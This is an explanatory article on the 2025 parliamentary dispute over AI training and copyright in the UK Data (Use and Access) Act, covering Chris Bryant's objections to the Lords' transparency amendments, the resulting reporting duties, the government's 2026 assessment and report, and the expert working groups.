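# Chris Bryant's concessions on AI and copyright in the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

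## The copyright dispute and why Bryant refused a transparency duty

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom statute on how businesses and public bodies share and reuse data. It became law on 19 June 2025, after weeks in which the House of Lords kept adding rules on the use of copyright works to develop artificial intelligence, which the original Bill had not covered. Chris Bryant, a Labour MP, took the Bill through the House of Commons and argued for rejecting those rules. He was responsible for the Bill as minister for data protection and telecoms at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He was also minister for creative industries, arts and tourism at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, and the Bill's angriest critics came from the creative industries.

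On 7 May 2025 John Whittingdale, a Conservative who had held roles in both the culture and technology departments, asked Bryant not to forget his culture job while doing his technology one. According to Hansard, the official record, as republished by Westminster Brief, Bryant answered that he could apply his knowledge of each sector to the other.

The previous Conservative government had drafted most of the Bill, and Labour revived it after the 2024 election. Its main parts dealt with digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and "smart data" schemes, which let customers pass their records from one company to another, as open banking already does. The Bill had no clause on copyright or AI when introduced, but MPs repeatedly asked Bryant to remove "the opt-out clause", and he had to explain that it didn't exist. On 10 June he was still complaining that the *Guardian*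 had called the legislation "the AI Bill".

### What the law allowed and what ministers proposed

UK copyright law forbids copying a protected work without the owner's permission unless a statutory exception applies. The relevant exception for AI, text and data mining, lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Ministers added it in 2014 as section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and it covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs a licence. Bryant told MPs that this was clear and needed no clarifying.

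His assurance covered only "activities in the UK", but developers do much of their copying in other countries. Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary and Bryant's superior, told the Commons on 22 May that Britain should not pretend to have extraterritorial reach that it lacked, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. Kyle also called the existing law certain but "not fit for purpose".

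The government had opened a consultation on changing that law in December 2024, while the Bill was already in Parliament. The consultation paper set out four options:

- Option 0 left the law as it was.
- Option 1 strengthened copyright, so that developers would need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 created a broad text and data mining exception, open to commercial developers, with no way for owners to refuse.
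- Option 3 created a similar exception but let owners reserve their rights, and added transparency measures.

The government said it preferred Option 3, which would let developers train on a work unless its owner had objected. Critics called this the opt-out, but Bryant avoided that term and spoke of "rights reservation". He said the government would go ahead only if owners had workable technical measures for controlling the use of their works. The consultation closed in February 2025 with about 11,500 responses, and ministers later backed away from their preference.

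Ben Spencer, the Conservative who shadowed Bryant, blamed the consultation for the whole dispute. He said its foreword had described the copyright position as uncertain, and that naming a preferred option had "spooked the creative industry". His account of the politics seems about right. Nothing in the Bill weakened copyright, but it was the legislation before Parliament when writers and musicians became alarmed.

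### What the Lords asked for

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led the campaign there. Early in 2025 she persuaded peers to add five clauses to the Bill. These would have required ministers to make regulations for operators of general-purpose AI models and of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the internet. Operators would have had to comply with UK copyright law wherever the copying took place. They would also have had to name their crawlers and use separate ones for search and training, so that copyright owners could block the training crawler without dropping out of search results. Every month, operators would have had to update a disclosure of the addresses visited and the data used, in enough detail to identify individual works. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, would have enforced these rules with fines,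 and copyright owners could have sued for damages. The last clause required a review of technical measures.

The government removed the clauses in Commons committee in March. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, tabled them again on 7 May as new clauses 2 to 6, and the House voted on new clause 2, on complying with copyright law. Bryant dismissed it as telling people to obey the law, but it went further than that because it applied to copying done abroad. In February, Bryant had told Whittingdale that Kidron's amendments "do change copyright law", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*.

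Kidron and her allies then asked for less each time. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the official paper for the last Lords debate, has the full text of each version. Amendment 49B gave ministers twelve months to lay draft regulations requiring AI companies to publish what they had trained on, identify their bots and give copyright owners a way to find each of their works in the training data. The regulations could be lighter for small companies.

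Amendment 49D dropped the rules on bots and the search mechanism. It would have required developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which works they had used and how they had obtained them. Ministers would have had to lay the regulations no later than six months after the government's report on AI and copyright.

Amendment 49F, which imposed no duty on developers, required the government to publish a draft Bill on transparency within three months of that report and to send it to committees of both Houses for scrutiny.

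The Commons rejected every version. Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025), a page built on Parliament's voting data, gives the count for 7 May, and the same site gives the counts for the next three votes. The official Lords paper confirms the sequence of rejections but gives no numbers. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) lists 294 votes for the government on 14 May, compared with Beyond the Vote's 297, which doesn't change the result. Vaz (2025), a Labour MP's news page, matches Beyond the Vote's figures for 3 June.

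| Date (2025) | Question before the Commons | With the government | Against | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Add new clause 2, on compliance with copyright law | 287 | 88 | Beyond the Vote |
| 14 May | Reject 49B, transparency regulations within 12 months | 297 | 168 | Beyond the Vote |
| 22 May | Reject 49D, regulations after the government's report | 195 | 124 | Beyond the Vote |
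| 3 June | Reject 49F, a draft Bill on transparency | 317 | 185 | Beyond the Vote |
| 10 June | Reject 49F again and offer other amendments in its place | 303 | 189 | TheyWorkForYou |

Only six Conservatives voted for new clause 2, but a week later 90 voted to keep 49B. Spencer explained that his party had found the earlier versions too prescriptive but could support this one, which demanded less. Labour's majority was large enough that the main opposition party's support made no difference in the Commons.

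*UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the Lords accepted the Commons text on 11 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton had tabled another disclosure clause for that day, but it did not become law.

### Bryant's reasons and the replies

Bryant repeatedly argued that Parliament should legislate on AI and copyright "in the round" and not piecemeal. He meant that transparency was connected to licensing, technical measures and enforcement, and also to questions that hardly anyone in the debates had raised, such as whether AI-generated works should have copyright at all and whether performers should have rights over their own likeness. He also said that a list of millions of web addresses would help nobody, and that a prominent figure in music had told him disclosure in that industry would have to work quite differently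 from disclosure in publishing.

Bryant also gave a bargaining reason at the Bill's second reading in February. He hoped that AI companies and the creative industries would agree on a whole package, and he did not want to be "selling the pass" by settling parts of it early.

Bryant's argument is strong on design but weak on timing. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party told him on 7 May that generative AI was consuming the country's creative catalogue "as we speak". A week later, in the debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, said that some developers were pretending to negotiate licences with owners while scraping their works.

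Bryant replied that 49B would have no immediate effect either, because its regulations were months away. Spencer was astounded that a minister's main objection to a law was its run-in period, and he had a point, since twelve months is sooner than a Bill with no date. When an MP pressed Bryant for a timetable on 3 June, he answered "As soon as possible". By then the Lords had also adapted their demand to his own process, so that 49D and 49F would both have taken effect only after the government had reported.

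His most substantial objection was about enforcement. He said on 7 May that the Information Commissioner's Office had neither the skills nor the resources to police AI training, and that disclosure rules nobody can enforce are "worse than useless". No one had yet proposed a body that could do the job. When amendment 49B instead required ministers to devise the enforcement, he replied that a task that large needed its own Bill.

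The critics replied that copyright was hard to enforce because AI companies kept their training data secret. Spencer said on 3 June that copyright law is "a toothless instrument" while owners cannot find out what a model was trained on. Wishart argued that disclosure would make infringement so legally risky that AI companies would stop infringing, and would let courts settle test cases quickly.

Bryant came close to conceding that copyright owners need transparency to enforce their rights. He said on 14 May that without transparency "it is worth nothing", and he worried that Getty Images could afford to go to court while an individual artist could not. Westminster Brief's text of the 10 June debate shows that he held up the 1988 Act and pointed out that copyright owners, not the government, bring infringement claims. Owners can do that only if they know whom to sue and over which works. He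 had earlier said that campaigners could not both call the law clear and ask for new legislation, but a clear law can still be very hard to use against someone who keeps the evidence.

Bryant's practical worry still stands, because a developer might refuse to disclose and somebody would then have to compel it. But a lack of enforcement was more a reason to improve the amendments than to have none. The original clauses included fines and a right to sue, 49B borrowed the Bill's existing enforcement powers for smart data, and 49F said that the draft Bill "must make provision for enforcement".

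Bryant also objected to letting ministers write such law. Kidron's earlier versions relied on secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an Act and Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. Bryant said that in opposition he would have doubted whether this was a proper way to impose disclosure duties and perhaps create a new offence. Kyle added on 22 May that a later secretary of state could use the same powers very differently.

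The principle is respectable, but the government did not apply it consistently. The first part of the same Bill mostly gives ministers powers to set up smart data schemes by regulation. Bryant defended those powers in committee in March, saying that he was no great fan of secondary legislation but that it was important "where there is rapid technological change", according to Parallel Parliament. That reasoning seems to apply to AI as well. The 2014 mining exception was also made through secondary legislation.

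Polly Billington, a Labour MP, cited a precedent on 3 June. She said the Digital Economy Bill of 2010 had included a "Napster clause", named after the file-sharing service, which gave ministers reserve powers to act if illegal downloading severely damaged the music industry. She asked why the government, which was taking a power to report, would not also take a power to act on what it found. Bryant read the 2010 debates and told the House a week later that the Act had followed a White Paper and that most of it had never come into effect. His answer bears on whether the powers did any good, but it does not dispute Billington's point that Parliament could create them.

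Bryant argued against 49F on constitutional grounds on 3 June, saying that no Parliament can bind its successor and no session can bind a later one. According to Westminster Brief's text of the debate, he said he knew of no past Bill that had required a future Bill and specified its contents. He also asked who would decide whether the enforcement measures in the draft Bill were good enough. He thought a draft Bill would cause delay too, since the real one would still have to follow. Dinenage replied that he was dancing on the head of a pin.

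Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 was a recent precedent. It gave the environment secretary six months to publish a draft Bill, listed the environmental principles the Bill had to contain and required the Bill to set up an enforcement body. The government published the draft that December. Such a duty falls on a minister and leaves Parliament free to amend the draft, reject it or repeal the duty. The Commons' formal reason for rejecting 49F was only that the statement it required was unnecessary and that three months was not an appropriate deadline for draft legislation.

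The only formal reason the Commons gave for rejecting 49B and 49D was that each would involve "charges on public funds". This is financial privilege, the convention that the elected House controls spending. Wishart suspected that it was a device to stop the Lords from sending the same text back. Bryant said that the Speaker's office had made the ruling, under resolutions of 1671 and 1678, because any system of enforcement costs money.

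By June, Bryant had told the House that transparency was essential and that he understood the urgency, but he had refused every text that would have required it and declined to give a date for his own. He could win any vote in the Commons. In the Lords, Labour had barely a fifth of the members, and peers had spent nine and a half hours on the previous four rounds of ping-pong, the exchange of a bill between the Houses until they agree, according to the final debate in Westminster Brief. Delay was also risky because the European Union's decision to let personal data flow freely to Britain was due to expire that year, and Bryant said its renewal depended on the Bill becoming law.

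On 4 June Kidron promised to accept whatever the Commons did next, but the Lords still insisted on 49F that day. A bill is lost if one House insists on an amendment, the other insists on refusing it, and neither proposes an alternative. Rejecting 49F without offering an alternative would have put the whole Bill at risk, so Bryant's 10 June motion rejected it and offered the Lords earlier and fuller government reports instead.

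## The reports required by law

On 10 June, Bryant expanded an offer of reports he had made to the Commons on 7 May, the day the House voted down new clause 2. He had moved two government clauses that day. New clause 16 required an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation, and new clause 17 required a report on technical measures, AI developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. Both documents would be due within twelve months of Royal Assent, when a bill becomes law.

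According to the debate in Westminster Brief, Bryant thought the deadline would force the government to work on each issue, because everyone would "rant and rave" if it reported after a year that it had done nothing. When an MP asked whether the work could go faster, Bryant said he did not want to commit to a date unless he was certain he could meet it.

Whittingdale objected that the government would have had to carry out an economic assessment anyway. That was true if it meant to legislate, since its own rules on regulation require a full assessment alongside a bill, and it had already published a first one with the consultation in December 2024. Clause 16 went further by requiring an assessment whether or not a bill followed.

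Spencer said that ministers had announced "a plan to respond to their own consultation". This proved accurate, because the report they eventually published was also their response. But Bryant had just declined to say when he would respond, so a legal deadline was useful. Spencer's alternative, new clause 20, would also have relied heavily on reports, but it would have required a plan for transparency by 16 September 2025 and a formal statement of how copyright law applied to AI.

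Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP, warned that the government's timetable would delay any change in copyright law until near the end of the Parliament. Bryant ran out of time in his closing speech before he reached copyright, so he answered none of the MPs' concerns about it.

### From twelve months to nine

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, offered improved terms in the debates of 2 and 4 June, while peers were insisting on a draft Bill. Bryant told MPs that the government had tabled the amendments in the Lords but that nobody had moved them, because peers had chosen to insist on 49F. He therefore put them to the Commons on 10 June.

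His motion added two matters to the report, enforcement and models trained overseas. It also cut the time limit for both documents from twelve months to nine and required a progress statement to Parliament within six months. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) gives the wording that the Lords accepted the next day, under which ministers did not have to make the progress statement if they had already published both documents.

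Westminster Brief records Collins saying "Just three months" in the debate. Dinenage welcomed the additions but said that overseas training and enforcement should have been in the report from the start. She predicted that the government would spend nine months concluding that its preferred option was unworkable, which she said everyone already knew. Bryant replied that the two select committees had asked for some of these items, and that he and both secretaries of state had moved a long way since the Bill began.

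As Collins had correctly calculated, the amendments brought the deadline for the documents forward by three months, from 18 June 2026 to 18 March 2026. They made no provision for what should happen after that. The two added matters, training abroad and enforcement, were potentially more important than the earlier deadline. Developers do most of their training abroad. Bryant's best argument against Kidron had been that nobody knew who would enforce a transparency duty, and he had now obliged his own department to propose an answer.

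### What sections 135 to 137 require

Clause 16 became section 135 of the Act, clause 17 became section 136, and the progress statement became section 137. All three place duties on the Secretary of State.

Section 135 requires an assessment of the economic impact in the UK of each of the four options. The assessment must cover the impact on both "copyright owners" and "persons who develop or use AI systems", according to the wording quoted in *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing from the technology trade association CCIA. It must include the effects on individuals and on small and medium-sized businesses, and may consider alternatives. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that ministers had to publish the assessment and lay it before Parliament.

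Section 136 is longer. Its text, in *Part 7 Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, says that the report must "consider, and make proposals in relation to" five subjects:

- technical measures and standards for controlling the use of works and access to them;
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data;
- developers' disclosure of which works they use and how they get them;
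- licensing;
- enforcement, including by a regulator.

The sixth matter, overseas models, has its own subsection, which requires ministers to consider AI systems developed outside the UK, and make proposals about them, under each of the five headings. Ministers must also consider the likely effect of their proposals on copyright owners, developers and users of every size. A Labour backbencher had worried in May that small copyright owners would get less attention than small developers, but the Act names both.

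The sections do not require any company to disclose anything, nor do they require the government to legislate, choose an option or quantify any effect. Their strongest wording is "make proposals", which the Act does not define. A proposal to keep monitoring the market would arguably be enough.

Bryant signed the regulations that brought the three sections into force on 21 July 2025 (UK Government, 2025). The time limits ran from 19 June, the day the Act passed, and the Act counts that day as the first, so the six months allowed for the progress statement ended on 18 December. Liz Kendall (2025), who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, laid the statement on 15 December.

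The statement, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is short and mostly recounts meetings and restates the duties. It also gives new information about the consultation, whose responses were read by about eighty officials without using AI. Of those who answered the online survey, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 7% wanted no change in the law. The exception with an opt-out, which the government had preferred, was supported by 3%, and an exception without an opt-out by 0.5%. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, since most were creators and more than 3,000 of all consultation responses used template text.

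The statement said only that the departments had "commenced work" on the economic impact assessment, though two-thirds of the time allowed had passed. The duty to report provided the check on progress that Bryant had said it would, but Parliament had no power to act on what was reported.

### The economic impact assessment

Both main documents came out on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares the four options in words. It gives no monetary costs or benefits for any of them and does not name a preferred one.

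| Option | Copyright owners | AI developers | Users of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law as it is | Licensing grows, at a pace that depends on foreign law and blocking tools; small owners still struggle to enforce their rights | Copyright still discourages training large models in Britain | Adoption continues; copyright deters a few firms |
| 1: licences in all cases | Probably more income, chiefly for large owners, unless developers leave the UK market | Highest costs, hardest on small firms | More trust in models, but perhaps fewer of them and higher prices |
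| 2: broad exception | Probably less licensing income and less reason to invest in new work | Most favourable option | Possibly some growth |
| 3: exception with opt-out | Could gain or lose; highest compliance costs for owners | Better than today, less attractive than option 2 | Possibly some growth |

Nearly every entry depends on what happens in other countries, so the assessment tests the options against two scenarios. In the first, developers keep training abroad on works they find online without paying, so a British exception would change little for copyright owners. In the second, foreign courts or better blocking tools push developers into buying licences. A British exception would then cost owners more, because Britain would be one of the places where developers could avoid paying.

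The large figures in the assessment measure whole industries or the wider economy, and none of them estimates the effect of a copyright rule. The assessment values the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024, nearly 6% of the economy, and the AI sector at about £12 billion. The two overlap, since £62 billion of the creative total is software and computer services, which includes much of the AI sector. For 2030 it projects an AI sector worth £20 billion to £90 billion. It calculates this range by growing £11.8 billion at either 10% or 40% a year for six years, using growth rates from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. The use of AI across the economy might add a further £55 billion to £140 billion, based on estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

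The effects of copyright itself look modest or unclear where the document has evidence on them. About 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright risk was stopping or delaying their use of AI. Officials knew of no frontier model (one of the most advanced) trained in a British data centre. They thought copyright was probably one barrier, but also cited energy costs and the supply of computing power. Around one in three UK AI start-ups was reportedly considering a move abroad. More than a quarter of those firms gave funding or a larger market as the reason, and just over a tenth gave the regulatory environment.

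The assessment gives several reasons for not putting a price on the options. Companies rarely publish their licensing deals, so officials could not say what licences cost or who receives the money. They also did not know how many owners would opt out under option 3, or whether developers would respect those opt-outs. US courts had not settled whether training on unlicensed works is lawful. Developers might also come to rely more on synthetic (model-generated) data and need fewer human works. These are good reasons for giving wide ranges but less persuasive reasons for giving no estimates at all, since the same document includes a 2030 forecast for the AI sector whose upper figure is more than four times its lower one.

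Bryant had told MPs in May that the study would be a "full economic impact assessment" that went further than earlier ones. His department described the published study as an illustration and said a full assessment would come with any legislation. The December 2024 version had at least supported a preferred option. Whittingdale's point has therefore held up rather well, since ministers have yet to do the assessment they would have had to do anyway.

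A peer later asked whether a study with no preferred option met the legal duty. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 28 April 2026 that section 135 had required an assessment of each of the four options, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of the Act seems to support her.

A more serious gap is that the assessment did not estimate the cost of what the Lords had asked for. Amendments 49B and 49D would have kept copyright law as it was and added a transparency duty. Option 1 is the closest of the four options, but it would also require developers to license the works used to train models abroad before offering those models in Britain. Much of the harm predicted under option 1, such as companies withdrawing their models, comes from that extra rule. Section 135 allowed ministers to assess alternatives, but they chose to assess only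 the original four options.

### The report on the use of copyright works

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by saying that ministers will not change copyright law until they are confident the changes will work. It also drops the opt-out as the preferred option, as Dinenage had predicted. It has a proposal under each heading in section 136, but most are to monitor, gather evidence or encourage good practice. One of its firmest proposals is to end the special copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, a subject the Act had not mentioned.

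Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data. Creative businesses asked for a legal duty, while technology companies preferred general commitments led by industry. The government agreed that more openness about training data "can help right holders assert their rights", but left disclosure voluntary. It proposed to work with industry and experts on best practice, monitor how other countries' rules work, and use the results in "any future potential legislation".

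The impact assessment makes a better case for a transparency duty than the report does. It treats the secrecy of training data as a market failure and cites a survey of artists in which 22% knew that developers had used their work and 63% were unsure. It accepts that copyright owners cannot seek payment for uses they don't know about. Rules in the European Union and California might help British owners indirectly, because those rules cover many of the same companies. But the assessment notes that large owners who already operate in the EU would gain least from a similar British rule, while small owners who don't operate there would gain more. Bryant said he was worried about small owners when he compared Getty Images with an individual artist.

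The assessment also gives some support to Bryant's caution. It says that public summaries of training data are feasible but that listing every copyright work "may be unfeasible", much as Bryant had said of lists of web addresses. It cites no evidence for this. Niblett had argued in May that companies could make such a list, noting that a court had ordered OpenAI to tell authors whether it had used their works and that Meta staff had tried to remove files marked as pirated.

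The assessment also cites a survey, commissioned by CCIA, in which 83% of respondents from the UK AI industry expected a transparency rule to delay new services. It includes the caveat that CCIA's members mostly want a copyright exception. It also states that the EU's transparency rules have not driven leading developers out.

**Technical measures.** In May, Bryant wanted "a very simple system" that would let any copyright owner assert their rights across all platforms. If that were possible, he said, opt-out would look remarkably like opt-in. Ten months later, the UK Government's assessment found no single standard or tool that identifies a work online, its owner and the permission needed to use it.

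The most common tool is the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers to keep out. It works only if crawler operators obey it, and some do not. Owners must update the file as new crawlers appear, and blocking the wrong one can remove a site from search results. The file also protects only the site that hosts it. A photographer who posts pictures on social media depends on the platform, which may strip out the embedded metadata that identifies an image's owner.

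Stronger tools are spreading. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has begun blocking AI crawlers by default unless their operators pay, and by one estimate 79% of top news sites use some protection. Glaze and Nightshade alter images so that models learn the wrong things from them. Copyright owners bear the cost of this protection, and 93% of creative businesses have fewer than ten staff.

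The report concluded that existing tools do not meet all owners' needs and that too few developers adopt or comply with them. It proposed supporting market-led tools and keeping the need for regulation under review. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had explained on 7 May why that might fail. She said that technology companies have no incentive to build a rights system if they expect to get the works free without one, and that Bryant had to convince them he would impose one if they did not. The report's proposals do not seem to include such a threat.

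On access to data, the government said it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI development in the UK and proposed to collect more. The original case for an exception rested on this question, so the admission is awkward fifteen months after the consultation opened.

Ministers decided against intervening in licensing for now. Many creative organisations had also opposed a law on licensing and wanted transparency instead, so that they could negotiate for themselves. The assessment counted about 14 major deals in 2024 with content companies that have a British parent company. The buyers were four American companies. It is often unclear whether individual creators receive anything from such deals, though HarperCollins reportedly offered authors $2,500 a book under its agreement with Microsoft.

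The UK Government's report proposed looking for barriers to enforcement and considering a regulator if Parliament legislates on transparency. According to the assessment, a transparency regime might need a new body, and it is "not clear at this stage" who would pay for it. Bryant had rejected the Lords' proposals partly because they lacked an enforcer, and his own reporting duty did not produce one.

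**Models trained overseas.** Some respondents wanted UK copyright law to apply to any model on sale in Britain, wherever the developer had trained it. The report proposed to keep monitoring foreign markets and court rulings. The High Court had already ruled on imported models in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, but that judgment was under appeal. Of the four options, only option 1, which 88% of online respondents had chosen, would have brought models trained overseas under UK copyright rules.

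## The working groups of experts and parliamentarians

On 7 May, while introducing the clause on the report, Bryant told MPs that the technology and culture secretaries would co-ordinate "a special taskforce" to encourage technical measures. According to Westminster Brief, he also said the two secretaries would convene working groups on each subject the report had to cover, including licensing. He did not explain how the taskforce would relate to the working groups.

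On 22 May a Labour backbencher asked Kyle to chair a group that included representatives of both industries. According to Westminster Brief, Kyle told the House that he was setting up expert groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, and that members of both Houses would see the outcome.

Bryant went further on 3 June, guaranteeing that "everyone in the room" would include British technology firms as well as the large American ones. He also said that the groups might produce "interim voluntary arrangements" to operate until the government found longer-term solutions. Of everything he offered, this came closest to helping copyright owners before any new law, but he refused to make it a condition of the talks.

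By 10 June Bryant was describing two expert groups, one on transparency and one on technical solutions, and no longer listed licensing. He added a cross-party group of MPs and peers, which he called an "informal sounding board". His first description could be taken to mean that its members would join the experts' meetings, but he then said it was best to keep the parliamentarians and experts apart.

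The Act does not mention these groups, so a minister who failed to convene them would have broken a promise to the House but not the law. The government was also not obliged to publish minutes.

Bryant wanted so many people involved because he thought licensing would have to work differently for words, images, music and sound. He didn't explain most of his reasons, but the UK Government's March 2026 report gives several. Music files often lose the data that identifies their owners when somebody copies a track into an online video. Record labels prefer to license recordings directly because, they say, collective licences, which cover many owners' works at once, earn a fraction as much. News publishers made 68% of the publicly announced AI licensing deals between March 2023 and February 2025, while image companies made 14%. Disclosure is also hard to standardise across media, since a songwriter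 would learn little from a list of web pages if the song was on hundreds of other people's sites.

### The objections in Parliament

The parliamentary group started badly. On Friday 6 June Kyle wrote to the chairs of the culture and technology select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine those departments' work. He invited them to send representatives to the new group, which would give Parliament "a voice directly into DSIT", his department, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

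Dame Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs, told the Commons on 10 June that the invitation had arrived late on Friday night in an unmonitored inbox, and that every MP had received an email about the plan the next morning. Her larger objection was that select committees scrutinise the government while ministers make policy, and that combining the two was "not really appropriate". A committee would find it awkward to criticise a policy it had privately helped to shape.

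Bryant said he completely agreed about keeping scrutiny separate. He apologised for the misdirected email and for the "inadvertent discourtesy", and offered to meet Hillier and the two chairs to work out what form the group should take. He said ministers were trying to involve as many members as possible and might sometimes move faster than people wanted.

Kyle apologised in writing on 19 June, admitting that "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers" the government had failed to consult the chairs first (quoted in Beyond the Vote). He also said that his department, not Parliament, would run the group, and that it would complement the committees' work. This largely met Hillier's objection, but it left ministers in charge of the group that was supposed to convey Parliament's views to them.

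Dinenage called the group "a distraction technique" to draw attention away from the mess the government had made of the Bill. In the 10 June debate, as published by Westminster Brief, she also worried that ministers would use the group merely to report on their own talks with AI developers and copyright owners. Spencer joked that the next offer might be a citizens' assembly. Wishart, by contrast, said the group excited him more than any of the government's other proposals. James Frith, a Labour MP, welcomed the expert groups but asked ministers to consult on their terms of reference instead of presenting them as already settled.

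### The group that had already failed

Dinenage had good reason to be suspicious, because the previous government had tried the same thing. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government body for copyright, announced a copyright exception that would allow text and data mining for any purpose, with no way for owners to opt out. After the creative industries protested, ministers dropped the plan and the office set up a working group to write a voluntary code of practice. According to *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, the office published the group's terms of reference and members as work began. In February 2024 the government announced that the group would not be able to agree an effective code.

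MPs disagreed about who was to blame for the group's lapse. Dinenage told Bryant on 3 June that it "fell into abeyance because the AI companies did not engage". A week later, when she raised it again, Kyle called out "They cancelled it", meaning the Conservatives. She replied that the AI companies had walked away.

Both accounts could be true, since a government can cancel talks that one side has already abandoned. Dinenage's committee had examined the talks at the time, which makes her account somewhat more credible. She said the talks failed because the status quo suited developers acting in bad faith, who thought they had nothing to lose by continuing to take works without paying.

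She had asked Bryant on 3 June whether the same thing could happen again. According to Westminster Brief, he answered, "We will make sure that they engage". He thought the campaign in both Houses would push people to take part, and said every indication so far was that everyone wanted to sit down together. He did not say what ministers would do if a company attended the meetings but agreed to nothing.

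### Who met, and when

Kyle and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, chaired the first talks in London on 16 July 2025. The UK government announced in *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions to AI*, a press release, that "newly formed expert working groups" were launching that day and that regular meetings would follow. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance, a science minister, told a peer that the talks were the first of three initial meetings.

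The groups then seem to have returned to the planning stage. On 17 September, the day after the third meeting, the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to an MP who had asked for the membership, minutes and terms of reference. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) shows that he promised a list of attendees and the terms "in due course" and did not mention minutes. On 5 November he was still telling MPs that "we are establishing technical working groups", according to Parallel Parliament. Bryant had moved to a trade post in the September reshuffle.

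Four technical groups met between 24 November and 4 December, more than five months after Bryant described two groups. In the attendance lists in *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025), the UK government calls the three earlier meetings "ministerial-led roundtables".

| Date (2025) | Meeting | Led by | Entries on attendance list | AI developers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | First roundtable | Ministers | 18 | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
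| 23 July | Second roundtable | Ministers | 18 | Google, Microsoft, Synthesia |
| 16 September | Third roundtable | Ministers | 33 | Anthropic, Apple, Cohere |
| 24 November | Wider protections for creators | Culture department official | 15 | Meta, Anthropic, Synthesia |
| 25 November | Control and technical standards | Culture department's chief scientific adviser | 15 | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic |
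| 2 December | Information and transparency | Technology department official | 16 | Google, OpenAI, Meta |
| 4 December | Licensing | Head of the Intellectual Property Office | 16 | Amazon, Isomorphic Labs |

AI companies did attend, as Bryant had said they would. Most of the largest American developers came at least once, as did British firms such as Faculty AI and Synthesia, which makes AI video. Stability AI, the London company that Getty Images had sued, did not attend.

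But no single meeting had "everyone in the room". OpenAI and Meta attended the first roundtable, and Google and Microsoft the second. The Society of Authors was invited only to the second, so it did not meet OpenAI at any of the seven meetings. The BBC was the only organisation listed at more than one roundtable. Ministers also divided the technical groups by policy subject, so music, publishing and film companies shared sessions instead of working through the differences between media that Bryant had stressed.

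Spotlight (2025), a casting service for actors, complained to the two departments in July that the working group included no organisation led by or representing performers. The press release had named only eight members. Equity, the performers' union, attended the second roundtable on 23 July and the November session on protections for creators, so the government did fill that gap.

Individual creators were less well represented in the transparency group, the session that mattered most to the Lords' campaign. The group included Sony Music, the Publishers Association and the Motion Picture Association. The only union listed was Bectu, which represents film and television crews among others, and no organisation for authors, musicians or photographers was listed.

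Several organisations representing creators attended the licensing group, including the Musicians' Union and collecting societies for authors and visual artists, but few likely buyers of licences did. OpenAI and Perplexity, which the March report identifies as the companies most often announcing licensing deals, did not attend, and Perplexity missed all seven meetings.

The parliamentary group took almost as long to start. In October a minister told the Commons that the government was still "establishing" it, according to Westminster Brief. The UK Government's December progress statement reports one meeting with interested peers in November and one with interested MPs in December. Participants discussed transparency, licensing, payment for creators and workable technical solutions. The statement calls the meetings an "open forum to discuss and update Parliamentarians" on the government's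 policy principles, which is fairly close to what Dinenage had feared, although members were able to give their views. There appear to be no public minutes or attendance lists for either meeting.

### What the meetings produced

The transparency group's task was to explore what a legal duty might contain. According to the March report, participants generally accepted that copyright owners need transparency to license and enforce their rights, but disagreed about how detailed it should be. Some, mostly from the creative industries, wanted developers to keep detailed records that owners could consult when necessary. Others thought this too heavy a burden, especially for small AI firms. Owners also wanted crawlers to be identifiable by purpose, as Kidron's original clauses would have required, so that they could block some and admit others.

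The standards group discussed whether to attach permissions to each work or to a whole website. Several attendees favoured marking each work because it gives the owner finer control, even though metadata can be stripped out. Some members wanted a law requiring developers to respect such signals, and others wanted to leave room for industry to experiment. Oliver Ilott, the official who had chaired the transparency session, later gave peers an example of the difficulties the technical talks had uncovered. If a blogger quotes a novel in a review, nothing in the page's data marks which paragraph belongs to the novelist, so a developer cannot tell that the novelist's objection applies to it.

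The licensing group said ministers should not legislate on licences. In the session on wider protections, officials asked for views on digital copies of a person's voice or face. The groups also discussed labels for AI-generated material. Most participants thought labels were helpful when AI had made the whole work.

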